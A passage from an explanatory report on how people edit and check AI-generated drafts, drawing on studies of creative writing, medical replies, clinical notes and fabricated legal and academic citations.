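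Both reviews in each pair cover the same paper, so differences between papers can't explain the results, but differences between reviewers might. Someone who has a review generated may have read the paper less closely or know the field less well, and would perhaps have written a different review even without AI. The detector also makes mistakes. The comparison covers only reviews that the detector classed as fully generated, so it provides little evidence about reviewers who edit a draft carefully.

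### The voice

When van Nuenen had models rewrite personal stories, the rewrites mostly kept the meaning, with similarity scores of 0.84 to 0.90 against 0.22 for random pairs of stories, but they changed how the narrators related to their own experience. The rewrites spent fewer words recounting events and more reflecting on them. They also replaced links such as "because" with abstract nouns. In an invented example, "I was shaking because he still hadn't called" might become "Looking back, that night taught me about uncertainty". The second version is about the same night but omits the reason for the shaking.

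Asking the models to keep the author's voice did more to reduce additions, such as dramatic phrasing, than to reduce the loss of contractions and uses of "I". These losses are hard to catch because a writer checking a draft notices what is there more easily than what is missing.

A model can also shift a writer's voice and subject matter towards a particular culture. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write four short texts in English about a favourite food, a public figure, a festival, and a request to their boss for two weeks' leave. Some wrote alone, and others saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o. The most common suggestions included pizza and sushi for food, and Christmas for festivals.

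With the suggestions, the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans. They changed some of their examples and described their own food and festivals as a Western outsider might. The model wrote about 53% of the text in their essays, compared with 42% for the Americans. They edited at least one suggestion in 63.5% of tasks, compared with 59.4% for the Americans, so many were already adapting what they accepted. The groups were small, with only 24 Indians writing unaided. GPT-4o switched to Indian suggestions once the text gave it an Indian context, so a writer who mentions Diwali in their notes should get a more suitable draft than one who asks for a paragraph about a favourite festival.

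Some people notice the loss of voice. In the study about money and happiness, heavy users of a model rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people without a model did, but were just as satisfied with them. Baumler and colleagues' participants, who had edited their drafts, noticed no such loss, although software detected one.

### Which changes a writer would endorse

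Some of these changes are improvements, like the advice about kettles in the water notice. One of Bhat and colleagues' interviewees said they would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the suggestions. Getting a new point from a model and agreeing with it is not obviously worse than getting it from a friend. Generated reviews with questions about reproducibility may also cover something that human reviewers neglect.

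People writing in a second language may have good reason to want the standard register. Röttger and colleagues found that AI assistance quadrupled the odds that readers would take the writer for a native English speaker. In a game with real money, readers also entrusted AI-assisted writers with about 1.6 pence more out of 20. Someone may be happy to sound American when asking an American boss for leave, but annoyed if AI leads them to name pizza as their favourite food. Agarwal and colleagues measured the shift in style but not whether the Indian writers minded it.

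The writers in the British study could also compare the generated paragraph with their own, which they had written first. They still preferred the generated one in 63% of cases, and 52% of the time they gave as a reason that it reflected their opinion better. Although this looks like endorsement, answers varied widely when Röttger and colleagues asked how acceptable particular changes would be.

| Change in how readers saw the text or its writer | Size (points out of 100) | How acceptable writers found it (0 to 100) |
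|---|---|---|
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| More relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| More extreme politically | +4.5 | 35.0 |

Writers who prefer the generated paragraph for its clarity also get its more extreme stance. The two are hard to separate, because readers who found a paragraph clear and confident also tended to find it extreme. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance had no reliable effect. Röttger and colleagues then generated several versions and used software trained on readers' ratings to pick the one closest to the writer's stance. This cut the added extremity by 55%, but it also cut the gains in clarity and confidence by about 27%, and writers preferred the generated paragraph in 49% of cases, down from 59%.

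We can reasonably say that writers endorse a change if they would keep it after seeing what it replaced and how it altered the message. Being free to edit isn't enough. Bhat and colleagues' interviewees felt in control because they could reject any suggestion, but they had no say in which ones appeared. In the experiments with slanted models, similar people moved towards opposite views depending on an instruction to the model that they couldn't see. Even if each argument was sound, writers who saw mostly one side had less to weigh it against.

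Röttger and colleagues doubt that the problem is writers not knowing how AI changes what they say. They warned a new group of writers that AI tends, for example, to make political opinions seem more extreme, but the warning did not make the writers edit more or like the generated paragraphs less. The writers may have accepted more extreme opinions in exchange for clearer writing. But a writer can believe the warning and still miss the exaggeration in a particular paragraph, so the experiment does not rule out that they failed to notice it.

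Mor Naaman, who worked on the slanted-model experiments, told Science News that he uses AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows "the seed is mine". The British writers had also written down their own thoughts first, but most still chose the generated paragraph and left it unedited. Writing first gives people something to check the draft against, but they still have to compare what the two versions claim and how strongly, as well as which reads better.

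## What does it take to edit a generated draft well?

Few of the people in the experiments described so far were trained writers, and most of them changed little in the drafts. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) hired 18 people trained in creative writing to edit 1,057 paragraphs generated by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The paragraphs averaged 205 words, and a batch of 25 typically took three hours to edit. That is about seven minutes a paragraph, roughly twice as long as Noy and Zhang's participants spent on a text after pasting in a draft.

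Each paragraph was a response to a question that GPT-4o had derived from a published paragraph. Most of the sources were *New Yorker* short stories, and the rest were travel and food writing, personal essays and advice columns. The prompt included instructions to be original, avoid clichés and keep the language plain, but the models still produced plenty of clichés.

### Seven recurring faults

The researchers first had eight writers edit 200 paragraphs and label each problem in their own words. The writers came up with 50 labels, many with similar meanings, such as "Show don't tell" and "Unnecessary because implied". The researchers merged these into seven faults, keeping only those that at least four writers had raised. The seven faults covered nearly every edit in the main study, where writers chose "Other" for only 10 of 8,035 edits. The examples below are invented.

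| Fault | Generated | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward word choice and phrasing | The rain seemed to intensify its presence. | The rain got heavier. |
| Poor sentence structure | The bus was late, the driver, who was new, took a wrong turn, and the clinic had shut when they arrived, nobody having called. | The bus was late and the new driver took a wrong turn. Nobody had called the clinic, and it had shut when they arrived. |
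| Unnecessary exposition | He slammed the door, making it clear that he was angry. | He slammed the door. |
| Cliché | Her heart sank when she saw the bill. | She saw the bill and put her coat back on. |
| Lack of specificity and detail | The shop sold all kinds of useful things. | The shop sold fuse wire and school socks. |
| Purple prose | Dawn draped its golden shawl over the slumbering car park. | The sun came up over the car park. |
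| Tense inconsistency | He opens the letter and read it twice. | He opened the letter and read it twice. |

The first four rows account for 28%, 20%, 18% and 17% of the edits, and the last three share the remaining 17%. The proportions were similar for all three models, and so were the writers' quality scores.

Some faults were recurring phrases. Generated paragraphs often contained phrases like "a mix of fear and", which the writers changed 54% of the time. The word "unspoken" appeared in about 15% of the paragraphs. One writer objected to "seemed to" before a verb unless there was real doubt about what happened.

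The seven faults work better as a list of things to look for than as a way to classify each problem. When three writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, they averaged 9.4, 6.3 and 6.0 edits per paragraph. On average, a little over half of the text that one writer marked was also marked by another (a score of 0.57, where 1 is full agreement). The score fell to 0.23 when a match also required naming the same fault. In one paragraph, numbers glared at the narrator "like an unsolvable riddle". One writer called this a cliché and changed it to "The numbers stared back". Another called it unnecessary exposition and deleted it.

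Writers also scored each paragraph from 1 to 10 before editing it. Paragraphs that scored 2 got 10.2 edits on average, and those that scored 10 got 2.4. Clichés and awkward phrases became rarer as scores rose. But writers cut needless explanation and added missing detail about as often in high-scoring paragraphs as in low-scoring ones, so a draft that reads smoothly may still need both kinds of edit.

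### One paragraph, edited

Suppose the volunteer editor of a village newsletter wants a paragraph about a shop that is closing. The editor tells a chatbot the names of the shop and its owner, the closing date, and that the shop has been there for over 40 years. The chatbot writes this paragraph.

> For over forty years, Pask's Hardware has been the beating heart of the village. Its shelves whisper of bygone days, each dusty drawer a treasure chest of forgotten possibilities. Ron Pask greets every customer with a smile and always found time to help, he knew where everything was, no problem was too small, which showed how much he cared. His knowledge seemed to encompass a wide range of household repairs. Now Ron is retiring, and the shop will close its doors for the last time on Saturday 29 May, marking the end of an era.

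The volunteer can repair six of the faults without knowing anything about the shop.

1. Cliché: "The beating heart of" and "marking the end of an era" would suit any shop. The volunteer cuts both, along with "no problem was too small", and shortens "close its doors for the last time" to "close".
2. Purple prose: The sentence about whispering shelves gives no information, so it goes.
3. Unnecessary exposition: "Which showed how much he cared" explains what readers can work out from the help Ron gives.
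4. Poor sentence structure: Commas hold together what is left of the long sentence about Ron. The volunteer splits it in two.
5. Tense inconsistency: The draft moves from "greets" to "found" and "knew". The shop is still open, so all three verbs go into the present.
6. Awkward phrasing: "His knowledge seemed to encompass a wide range of household repairs" becomes "He can fix most things in a house".

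> Pask's Hardware has been in the village for over forty years. Ron Pask greets every customer with a smile and always finds time to help. He knows where everything is. He can fix most things in a house. Now Ron is retiring, and the shop will close on Saturday 29 May.

This version has no errors, but with different names it would fit almost any hardware shop. The volunteer can fix that only by adding details the chatbot had no way of knowing.

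> Pask's Hardware closes on Saturday 29 May, after 41 years. Ron Pask is 74 and can't manage the ladder any more. In January he sold Jean Tully a hinge for her back gate, then went round after closing time to fit it. Everything in the shop is half price from Monday 24 May, and the key-cutting machine is moving to the post office.

The final version contains none of the sentences the volunteer repaired in steps 4 to 6. If they had started by asking what people in the village would want to know, they would have written about the hinge and the half-price sale straight away, without having to correct the tense of "found".

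### How well a model edits itself

Steps 1 to 6 look like work a model could do, and Chakrabarty and colleagues tested this. Their system uses a model to mark the faulty passages in a paragraph and name the fault in each. The model then rewrites each passage using a prompt for that fault, which includes 25 examples of the writers' repairs. Twelve of the writers ranked three versions of each paragraph: unedited, edited by a writer and edited by the model. They didn't know which was which, and none of them ranked a paragraph they had seen before. Three writers ranked each of 200 sets.

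The writer's version ranked first 65% of the time and had an average rank of 1.5, where 1 is best. The model's version averaged 1.99 and the unedited version 2.51. Automatic editing therefore improved the average rank about half as much as professional editing did.

For half of the sets, the model skipped the first step and rewrote the passages that a writer had marked. Those versions also averaged 1.99, so better marking of the faults didn't help, and the model's weakness lay in the rewriting. It was good at simplifying purple prose, and often at cutting an explanation added to the end of a sentence. It was worst at adding detail. In one case the original described a man who seemed to embody the city's frustrations, and the model gave him a face like a "topographic map of the city's corruption". In another, a character's irritation at a thumping noise gave way to calm. The model made the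 thumping hypnotic, while the writer added the character's thought that someone else must be awake too.

The study covers creative writing only, and the judges came from the group that had done the editing, so they may have shared its tastes. The models also date from 2024.

### When a model has trained on an author's books

Training a model can remove many of the faults that trained readers object to in its writing. For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked 28 writers, nearly all from American master's programmes in creative writing, to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood and Kazuo Ishiguro. For each passage of 200 to 450 words, the writers got 20 extracts from the author's work, a description of the author's style and a detailed description of the passage's content. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same material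 in a prompt.

For each of 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the author's complete works, leaving out the passage to be imitated. The writers and 131 college-educated people recruited online then judged pairs of passages, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing the source. No writer judged their own work.

| Judges | Chose the human passage when the model was only prompted | Chose the human passage when the model was fine-tuned |
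|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 82.7% | 37.8% |
| Other readers | 44.0% | 31.1% |

These figures are for writing quality, and the winner of each pair was the passage most of its judges preferred. When the trained writers judged closeness to the author's style, they went from choosing the human passage in 72.0% of pairs to 18.9%. Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that fine-tuning removed the clichés, awkward phrasing and ornate language the writers had used to recognise generated text.

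The result doesn't show that a fine-tuned model writes better than these people do in their own voices, because they were imitating someone else and may not have been good at it. The passages were also short. The model was given a detailed account of the content, so it didn't have to decide what to write about, and it could invent the smaller details because fiction doesn't have to be true. A model fine-tuned on every past issue of the newsletter might write about Ron Pask in the right tone but have no information about the hinge.

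The readers without training mostly explained their choices by saying a passage flowed well or was easy to follow. Some trained writers had done the same. One realised afterwards that they had been "looking primarily for just readability" and might have picked the easier text over the more unusual one. An editor who only smooths a draft will probably satisfy many readers, but will be working on a quality the draft already had.

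In *How Creative is AI writing?*, Asano and Bastos (2026) tested how readers respond to this kind of editing in Japanese fiction. They took the first halves of 25 stories by professional and amateur authors and gave each one four endings: the author's own, one that ChatGPT-4 wrote with no guidance, one it wrote from a detailed prompt, and one that a person and ChatGPT-4 wrote together. In the summer of 2024, 58 readers, most of whom wrote fiction or had studied literature, ranked the endings. First place earned 10 points, second 7, third 4 and last 1, so a type of ending that readers liked no more or less than the others would be expected to total 137.5 points over the 25 stories.

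| Ending | Average points |
|---|---|
| Person and ChatGPT-4 together | 145.0 |
| Author alone | 139.6 |
| ChatGPT-4, detailed prompt | 134.6 |
| ChatGPT-4, no guidance | 130.7 |

The only clear difference is between the top and bottom rows. The joint endings did not reliably score higher than the authors' own, but readers agreed about them more. The authors' endings got both the highest and the lowest scores, while few readers loved or hated the joint ones. In two focus groups with seven of the readers, people called the joint endings polished and a "safe" choice but not very original. Asano and Bastos attribute the joint endings' natural sound to adding proper names and rewriting nearly all the dialogue, two kinds of edit that replace something general with something particular.

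### Editing an account of someone else's work

An editor working with someone else's facts can mostly just polish the writing. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this with abstracts, the short summaries at the top of research papers. They recruited 300 people with a background in computer science, 297 of whom gave usable responses. Each person edited three abstracts, with extracts from the papers for reference. Some people got the published abstracts and others got versions that GPT-4o had written from the extracts. Within each group, only some knew the source. Three reviewers compared each edited abstract with the published one and voted on whether it did the research justice. Editors could earn a $15 bonus if at least two reviewers accepted their work.

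The researchers measured editing as the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one version into the other.

| Abstract | Source | Characters changed | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Hidden | 310 | 73.0% |
| Published | Disclosed | 248 | 73.6% |
| Generated | Hidden | 245 | 70.6% |
| Generated | Disclosed | 211 | 77.3% |

Hazra and colleagues conclude that beliefs about AI authorship drove much of the editing, more than the quality of the text did. Their figures support this only weakly. When people were told that a generated abstract came from AI, they edited about 35 fewer characters, a difference that could be due to chance. When they were told that an abstract was by a human expert, they edited 62 fewer, which was barely enough to rule out chance. The researchers write in their summary that people edited generated abstracts more once they knew the source, but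 on average people edited them less.

The text itself had a clearer effect. When people didn't know the source, they changed the generated abstracts less than the published ones and rated them more readable (73 out of 100 against 68). People with doctorates, however, edited the generated abstracts more heavily. They may have noticed problems behind the fluent wording that less experienced editors missed.

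People also made different edits depending on the starting text. In generated abstracts, they replaced nouns such as "manipulation" with verbs and tied each sentence more closely to the one before. In published abstracts, they tended to lengthen the openings. In interviews, six editors described simplifying the language of generated text and reordering human text to bring the main contribution forward. A detector still classed about four-fifths of the generated abstracts as AI-written after editing.

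The acceptance rates are too close to show that either starting point was better. Still, light polishing by someone who had not done the research was enough for reviewers to accept about three in four abstracts. But the editors had little chance to add anything, because all they knew about each study was in the extracts.

### How doctors refine generated answers

Doctors know things about their patients and hospital that the model doesn't, and their edits look quite different. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye surgeons at a hospital group in India answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a GPT-4o draft by hand, and a third told the model what to change.

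In the drafts they changed, the doctors made 63 deletions, 43 additions and 27 corrections, and reworded something for clarity only nine times. The creative writers' edits were mostly rewording. The two studies sorted edits differently, so the counts aren't directly comparable, but the contrast makes sense because a patient who asks about swimming needs an answer, and its style hardly matters. One doctor complained that the model was cautious and ambivalent on this question, when the answer should be a plain no for the first month.

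Most deletions removed a sentence or more, and doctors almost always cut the closing advice to consult a doctor. Some corrections fixed serious errors. One draft told patients that no needle goes into the eye during surgery, which is false. Another told them to go without food for six hours, which is right for a general anaesthetic, but cataract patients usually have a local one and need to fast for only two.

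Many of the doctors' edits adapted the drafts to local conditions. The prompt hadn't mentioned India, so the drafts gave prices in dollars and called one type of operation by a name these hospitals seldom use. Doctors changed the currency to rupees, substituted the name patients would hear, and added advice to avoid sunlight and dust. A better prompt could have prevented some of these edits. Sharma and colleagues recommend including the location and the hospital's practices in the prompt and asking for two sentences by default.

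Other doctors then rated the answers without knowing how they had been produced. Both kinds of answer that began as drafts scored higher for accuracy, completeness and safety than those written from scratch. The answers written from scratch were about a quarter as long, averaging 90 characters, which probably lowered their completeness scores.

Doctors took 52 seconds on average to write an answer and 28 to edit a draft by hand, but almost all of that saving came from drafts they left unchanged. They changed only 34 of the 144 drafts they could edit by hand, and those took 50 seconds each, about as long as writing from scratch. The other 110 must have taken about 21 seconds each. A draft of about 60 words takes around 15 seconds to read, which leaves about six to read the question and judge whether the answer is right. One doctor would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their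 hair, but admitted leaving in a draft's advice that they could do so after one because it was "not completely wrong".

Telling the model what to change worked well for additions, because the model found a place for the new point and matched the grammar. It was slow for everything else. Doctors needed 134 instructions to fix 51 drafts, and the drafts they changed this way took 85 seconds each. In five cases the model made the wrong change, such as deleting the second sentence instead of the third. Doctors might get faster, since the method was new to them. Three doctors who did one session on a phone preferred giving instructions there, because deleting a long passage on a small screen is tedious.

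### What translators learned

Translators have edited machine output for decades, and they usually agree on the purpose before they start. In light post-editing, which might be used for an internal memo, the translator makes the text accurate and understandable and leaves clumsy style alone. In full post-editing, which might be used for a brochure, the result has to be as good as a human translation. ISO 18587, an international standard from 2017, sets requirements for full post-editing and for the people who do it. Post-editors must have much the same command of languages and subject matter as other translators, and the standard recommends that they keep as much of the machine's output as possible.

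Keeping generated text saves work, but it also affects the finished text. Antonio Toral's *Post-editese* (2019) compared machine translations corrected by people with unaided human translations, using three collections of texts. Earlier studies had mostly counted errors and found the corrected translations as good as the unaided ones or better. Toral found that they were also simpler, more uniform and closer to the phrasing of the original language.

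The drawback is clearer in literary translation. In *Creativity in Translation* (2022), Guerberof-Arenas and Toral compared translations of a Kurt Vonnegut story from English into Catalan and Dutch. All the reviewers rated the unaided translations most creative, the edited machine translations next and the raw machine output last. The machine had translated difficult passages literally, and translators who began with a literal version found it harder to think of something else. Both studies used translation software older than today's chatbots, so the gap may have narrowed. But even the professional translators in the second study stayed close to the machine's draft.

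### What the editor has to decide

An editor first has to decide what the text is for, because its purpose determines which faults matter. The creative writers were editing paragraphs that no reader had requested, so they could judge only the quality of the prose. The eye surgeons were answering a patient's question, so they could leave a dull sentence alone but had to remove a well-written one that would confuse the patient. Editors who skip this decision tend to correct the draft sentence by sentence and accept the model's choice and order of points.

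Knowing the purpose also makes it easier to cut. A sentence can go, even if it has no errors, when the reader would know and do the same things without it. The thanks at the end of the notice about the water could go for this reason. Cutting before correcting saves effort. One surgeon had to make every correction twice because a draft would make the same point in two sentences.

Adding what the model lacked takes the most knowledge and is easily neglected. Only 8% of the creative writers' edits were insertions. A missing fact is easy to overlook, and it is hard to find a place for one in fluent text. One surgeon disliked editing by hand because a new sentence had to match the draft's grammar and it was hard to see where it should go. Some editors remove the few specifics a draft has, like the participant who changed "quick wit" to "love" in a set of wedding vows. Editors therefore do better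 to list what they know about the subject before reading the draft, then check whether the draft includes it.

The last part of the skill is recognising a draft that isn't worth editing. A wrong detail can be corrected and the rest kept, as with the number in the answer about fasting, but a wrong premise is a reason to start again because the other sentences depend on it. Once the doctor suspected that the patient with nausea was pregnant, neither the draft's diagnosis nor its advice about diet was useful. When the eye surgeons strongly disagreed with a draft, they usually deleted all of it and wrote their own answer. Those who could only give the model instructions sometimes typed the whole answer into the instruction box, so the draft had only given them more to read.

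## Do people catch the errors in a draft they did not write?

An editor can correct only what they notice, and in the best-known test of this, doctors overlooked two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Biro and colleagues published the experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. They recruited 20 primary care doctors from 13 sites of one hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area and had each of them review generated replies to 18 patients' messages in a simulation. The doctors could edit a reply or send it unchanged. Four of the replies contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

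- The name of a medicine had a typo.
- The advice on COVID-19 vaccination was out of date.
- The reply missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- The reply treated a child's illness as a stomach bug, although the symptoms pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can be fatal.

Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with each error. Seven to nine doctors sent each faulty reply unchanged. That leaves four to eight who edited the reply but left the error in, so a doctor can improve a text without checking it.

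In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, only one of 20 doctors dealt with all four errors in the AI-generated drafts, and five caught a child's diabetes. Afterwards, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use. At least 14 of the 15 who called them safe had just sent a reply with an error in it.

The experiment was so small that one doctor's response could change each percentage by five points, and its four errors can't represent everything that goes wrong in a draft. The doctors had no real patient to worry about, though they also had no full inbox waiting. Guo and colleagues found that clinicians in live pilots edited nearly every draft they used. Most importantly, every participant worked from drafts, so the experiment can't show how many doctors writing from scratch would also have suspected a stomach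 bug.

### Why checking is hard

Biro and colleagues attribute the misses partly to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. They also suggest that doctors tend to confirm an explanation they have just read, that a plausible diagnosis makes it harder to think of another, and that tired people check less. The experiment did not test these explanations, but other studies are relevant to some of them.

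Readers have little reason to suspect errors in fluent text. Much of the evidence comes from "ambient scribes", which record and transcribe a consultation, then use a language model to draft the clinical note for the doctor to approve. In *For the record*, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) reviewed 57 studies of software that drafts clinical records and found that the notes scored higher for organisation and readability than for accuracy. A doctor who judges a note by how well it reads will therefore tend to overrate its accuracy.

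*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a telephone consultation in which the doctor said aloud that they would normally examine the patient but couldn't. The generated note still had a physical examination section describing the patient's rash. Nothing on the page looks wrong, so only someone who remembers that the consultation was by telephone would notice the error.

In one study in O'Kane and colleagues' review, human checking cut the share of speech-recognition notes with a clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. People can therefore be good checkers, but this result may not carry over to AI-generated drafts. Errors in older dictation software were probably easier to see, because mishearing often leaves a sentence that makes no sense, whereas a sentence containing a language model's error usually still makes sense.

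Omissions are common, and they are a separate difficulty because a missing fact leaves nothing on the page to correct. One large study in the same review found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in generated notes, while 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts contained something the notes wrongly left out. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 doctors rated 356 notes that an AI scribe drafted for them. Their most frequent complaint was accidental omission, which affected 18% of the notes.

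The little evidence there is doesn't show that reviewers miss omissions more often than false statements, though one would expect them to. In a study by Biro and colleagues, doctors caught about a quarter to a third of each. The study tested only four errors, so the comparison is weak, but it makes sense that both rates were low. Even a false statement, such as outdated vaccination advice, looks wrong only to a doctor who knows the current guidance.

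People may also pay less attention when errors are rare. Biro and colleagues argue that people relax as a system proves reliable, and that a run of sound drafts may have made the doctors less vigilant. Their study could not test this because every doctor saw the same number of faulty drafts, four out of 18. If they are right, better models would make fewer errors, but each one could be more likely to get through.

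How many errors reviewers miss also depends on what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues, who work at the AI-evaluation firm Composo, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes. A suspected error counted only after two AI models had tried to refute it. When the researchers re-reviewed a sample with a lenient instruction instead of the strict one, the share of suspected errors accepted as errors rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. They also cite a scribe vendor's study of 385 consultations, in which clinicians without software help found errors in 6.2% of generated notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. Part of that gap comes from errors the clinicians missed, and part from the software's stricter standard.

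Notes that people write themselves are an imperfect standard too. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the same consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. O'Kane and colleagues report that AI was less likely than clinicians to omit information, but more likely to invent it or add irrelevant detail. A doctor who reviews an AI draft may therefore end up with a fuller note than they would have written, but one that includes a false statement introduced by the AI.

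### What goes wrong in drafted replies

Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, built a classification of errors from real drafts. Their dataset, from Stanford Health Care, contains 146,681 sets, each with a patient's message, the generated draft and the clinician's reply, covering October 2024 to January 2025. Seegmiller and colleagues at Dartmouth used a different dataset of similar size, which Patient Care's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes as about 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors at one rural health system.

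The classification has five broad domains, divided into 59 specific errors. One doctor used it to review 100 drafts, as did a model with access to clinicians' past replies to similar messages.

| Domain | Drafts with such an error, according to the doctor | According to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning | 54 | 36 |
| Communication and readability | 16 | 32 |
| Bias and stigma | 2 | 4 |
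| Accessibility | 1 | 0 |
| Privacy and security | 0 | 7 |
| Any error | 57 | 36 |

Chen and colleagues deliberately filled half the sample with drafts that software had flagged, so the 57 is not the share of all drafts with an error. Among 1,570 drafts sampled to match the mix of specialties, the software flagged 307, or about 20%. Its ten most common labels included "ambiguous or conflicting instructions" (a relative frequency of 22.7%), lack of empathy (8.6%), a message that was too short (7.9%) and a misread question (7.4%). The doctor thought many of the messages labelled ambiguous were perfectly clear, but found many more breaches of the clinic's own procedures, which staff often know but nobody has written down.

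Clinicians had used only 132 of the 1,570 drafts. The model found 0.27 errors per draft in the ones they used and 0.69 in the ones they discarded, so clinicians seem to avoid bad drafts. They were best at avoiding conspicuous faults, such as an incomplete answer, another patient's data or the wrong name in the greeting. A few subtler errors were slightly more common in the drafts they used, including not considering other diagnoses and not telling the patient to seek urgent care.

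Chen and colleagues expected this pattern, and it fits the idea that people screen for what looks wrong. But the used drafts contained only 36 errors, and the increases were about one percentage point or less, small enough for one or two errors to produce. The labels also describe the drafts before editing, so they don't show that any of these errors reached a patient.

### References that don't exist

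Missing a child's diabetes is a failure of medical judgement, but people also miss errors that are much simpler to check. Anyone can search for a cited court case or article to see whether it exists, yet invented ones still get through in large numbers.

In the best-known example, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions in which a party relied on AI-fabricated material. In late December 2025 it held 712 decisions, about 90% of them from that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal AI company Vaquill.

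Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, who may not know how to look up a case. Lawyers know how, but American decisions involving a lawyer still rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026, by Vaquill's count of the same data. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, counts 100 confirmed or suspected cases in the United Kingdom. These lists include only what a court or an opponent noticed, so part of the growth may come from judges looking harder. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes a filing with a different kind of error, police testimony that ChatGPT had invented.

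In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues examined 111 million references in 2.5 million research papers from four large online collections. They searched for each title in scholarly databases and then in Google Scholar. Some real references always fail to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, so they took the unmatched share before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess as invented. They estimated 146,932 invented references for 2025. They call this estimate conservative, though it assumes that the trend up to August continued for the rest of the year.

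By August 2025, invented references made up 0.39% of all references in new papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before publication, and 1.91% on SSRN, a similar site for the social sciences. Most were spread across many papers, with only a few in each. The share of arXiv papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by 0.1 points.

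This helps explain why people skip such a quick check. The papers in the study average about 44 references. At half a minute each, checking them all takes 22 minutes, and at arXiv's rate an author would find, on average, one invented reference in every six papers. (The rate is presumably higher for authors who have a model supply their references.) An author who checks every list will usually find nothing, and Biro and colleagues think that experience makes people stop looking.

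Later readers don't catch many either. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references in papers submitted to arXiv pass its moderators, whose job isn't to audit reference lists. The researchers also found the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Peer reviewers and editors presumably assumed that the authors had read what they cited.

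A second audit, by Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet*, found the same rise but far lower numbers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports fabricated references in one paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in 2026. The audit identified 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, according to Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 in a single month for the same archive of medical papers. The gap probably comes from their different methods. Topaz and colleagues identified individual fabrications and checked only references with a PubMed number, which an invented article is less likely to have. Zhao and colleagues infer a total from an excess of unmatched titles, without showing that any particular reference is false.

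### Aids to checking

A link beside each claim makes the source easier to find but doesn't guarantee that the source supports the claim. Legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering still gave false information at rates of 17% to 33%, according to a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). One British tribunal decision in Charlotin's database involved one invented case and four misrepresented ones. Hicks's employer, the non-profit Free Law Project, offers free tools that check filings against court records and readily expose cases that don't exist, but checking whether a draft describes a real case accurately requires reading the case.

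Links can also help software check a draft. Fox and colleagues cite a test in which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in generated summaries of hospital stays. But links don't help find omissions, because they can only accompany what the draft says.

A checklist can help people catch omissions, if someone can work out what belongs on it. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes software that lists facts from a patient's record that a generated summary may have left out. Two clinicians reviewed the ten most likely candidates for each of 25 summaries. At least one clinician judged 56% of the candidates to be meaningful omissions, and both confirmed 28%. For 24 of the 25 summaries, the list contained at least one omission that both confirmed. When a language model ran the whole search, both confirmed only 7% of its candidates. The test didn't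 measure how many omissions the clinicians would have found unaided.

Asking a second model to review the draft is easier, since it takes only a new chat. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. The same model then reviewed each text, either in the session that held the history of writing it or in a fresh session with only the finished text. The model caught 27% of the errors in the fresh session and 28% in a single review in the original session. When it reviewed the text twice in the original session, it caught 23% and raised more false alarms. The first version of the paper reported a clear advantage for the fresh session, but this disappeared after Song excluded one set of unverifiable records and averaged the repeated runs. In every condition, more than two-thirds of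 the problems the model reported were not among the planted errors.

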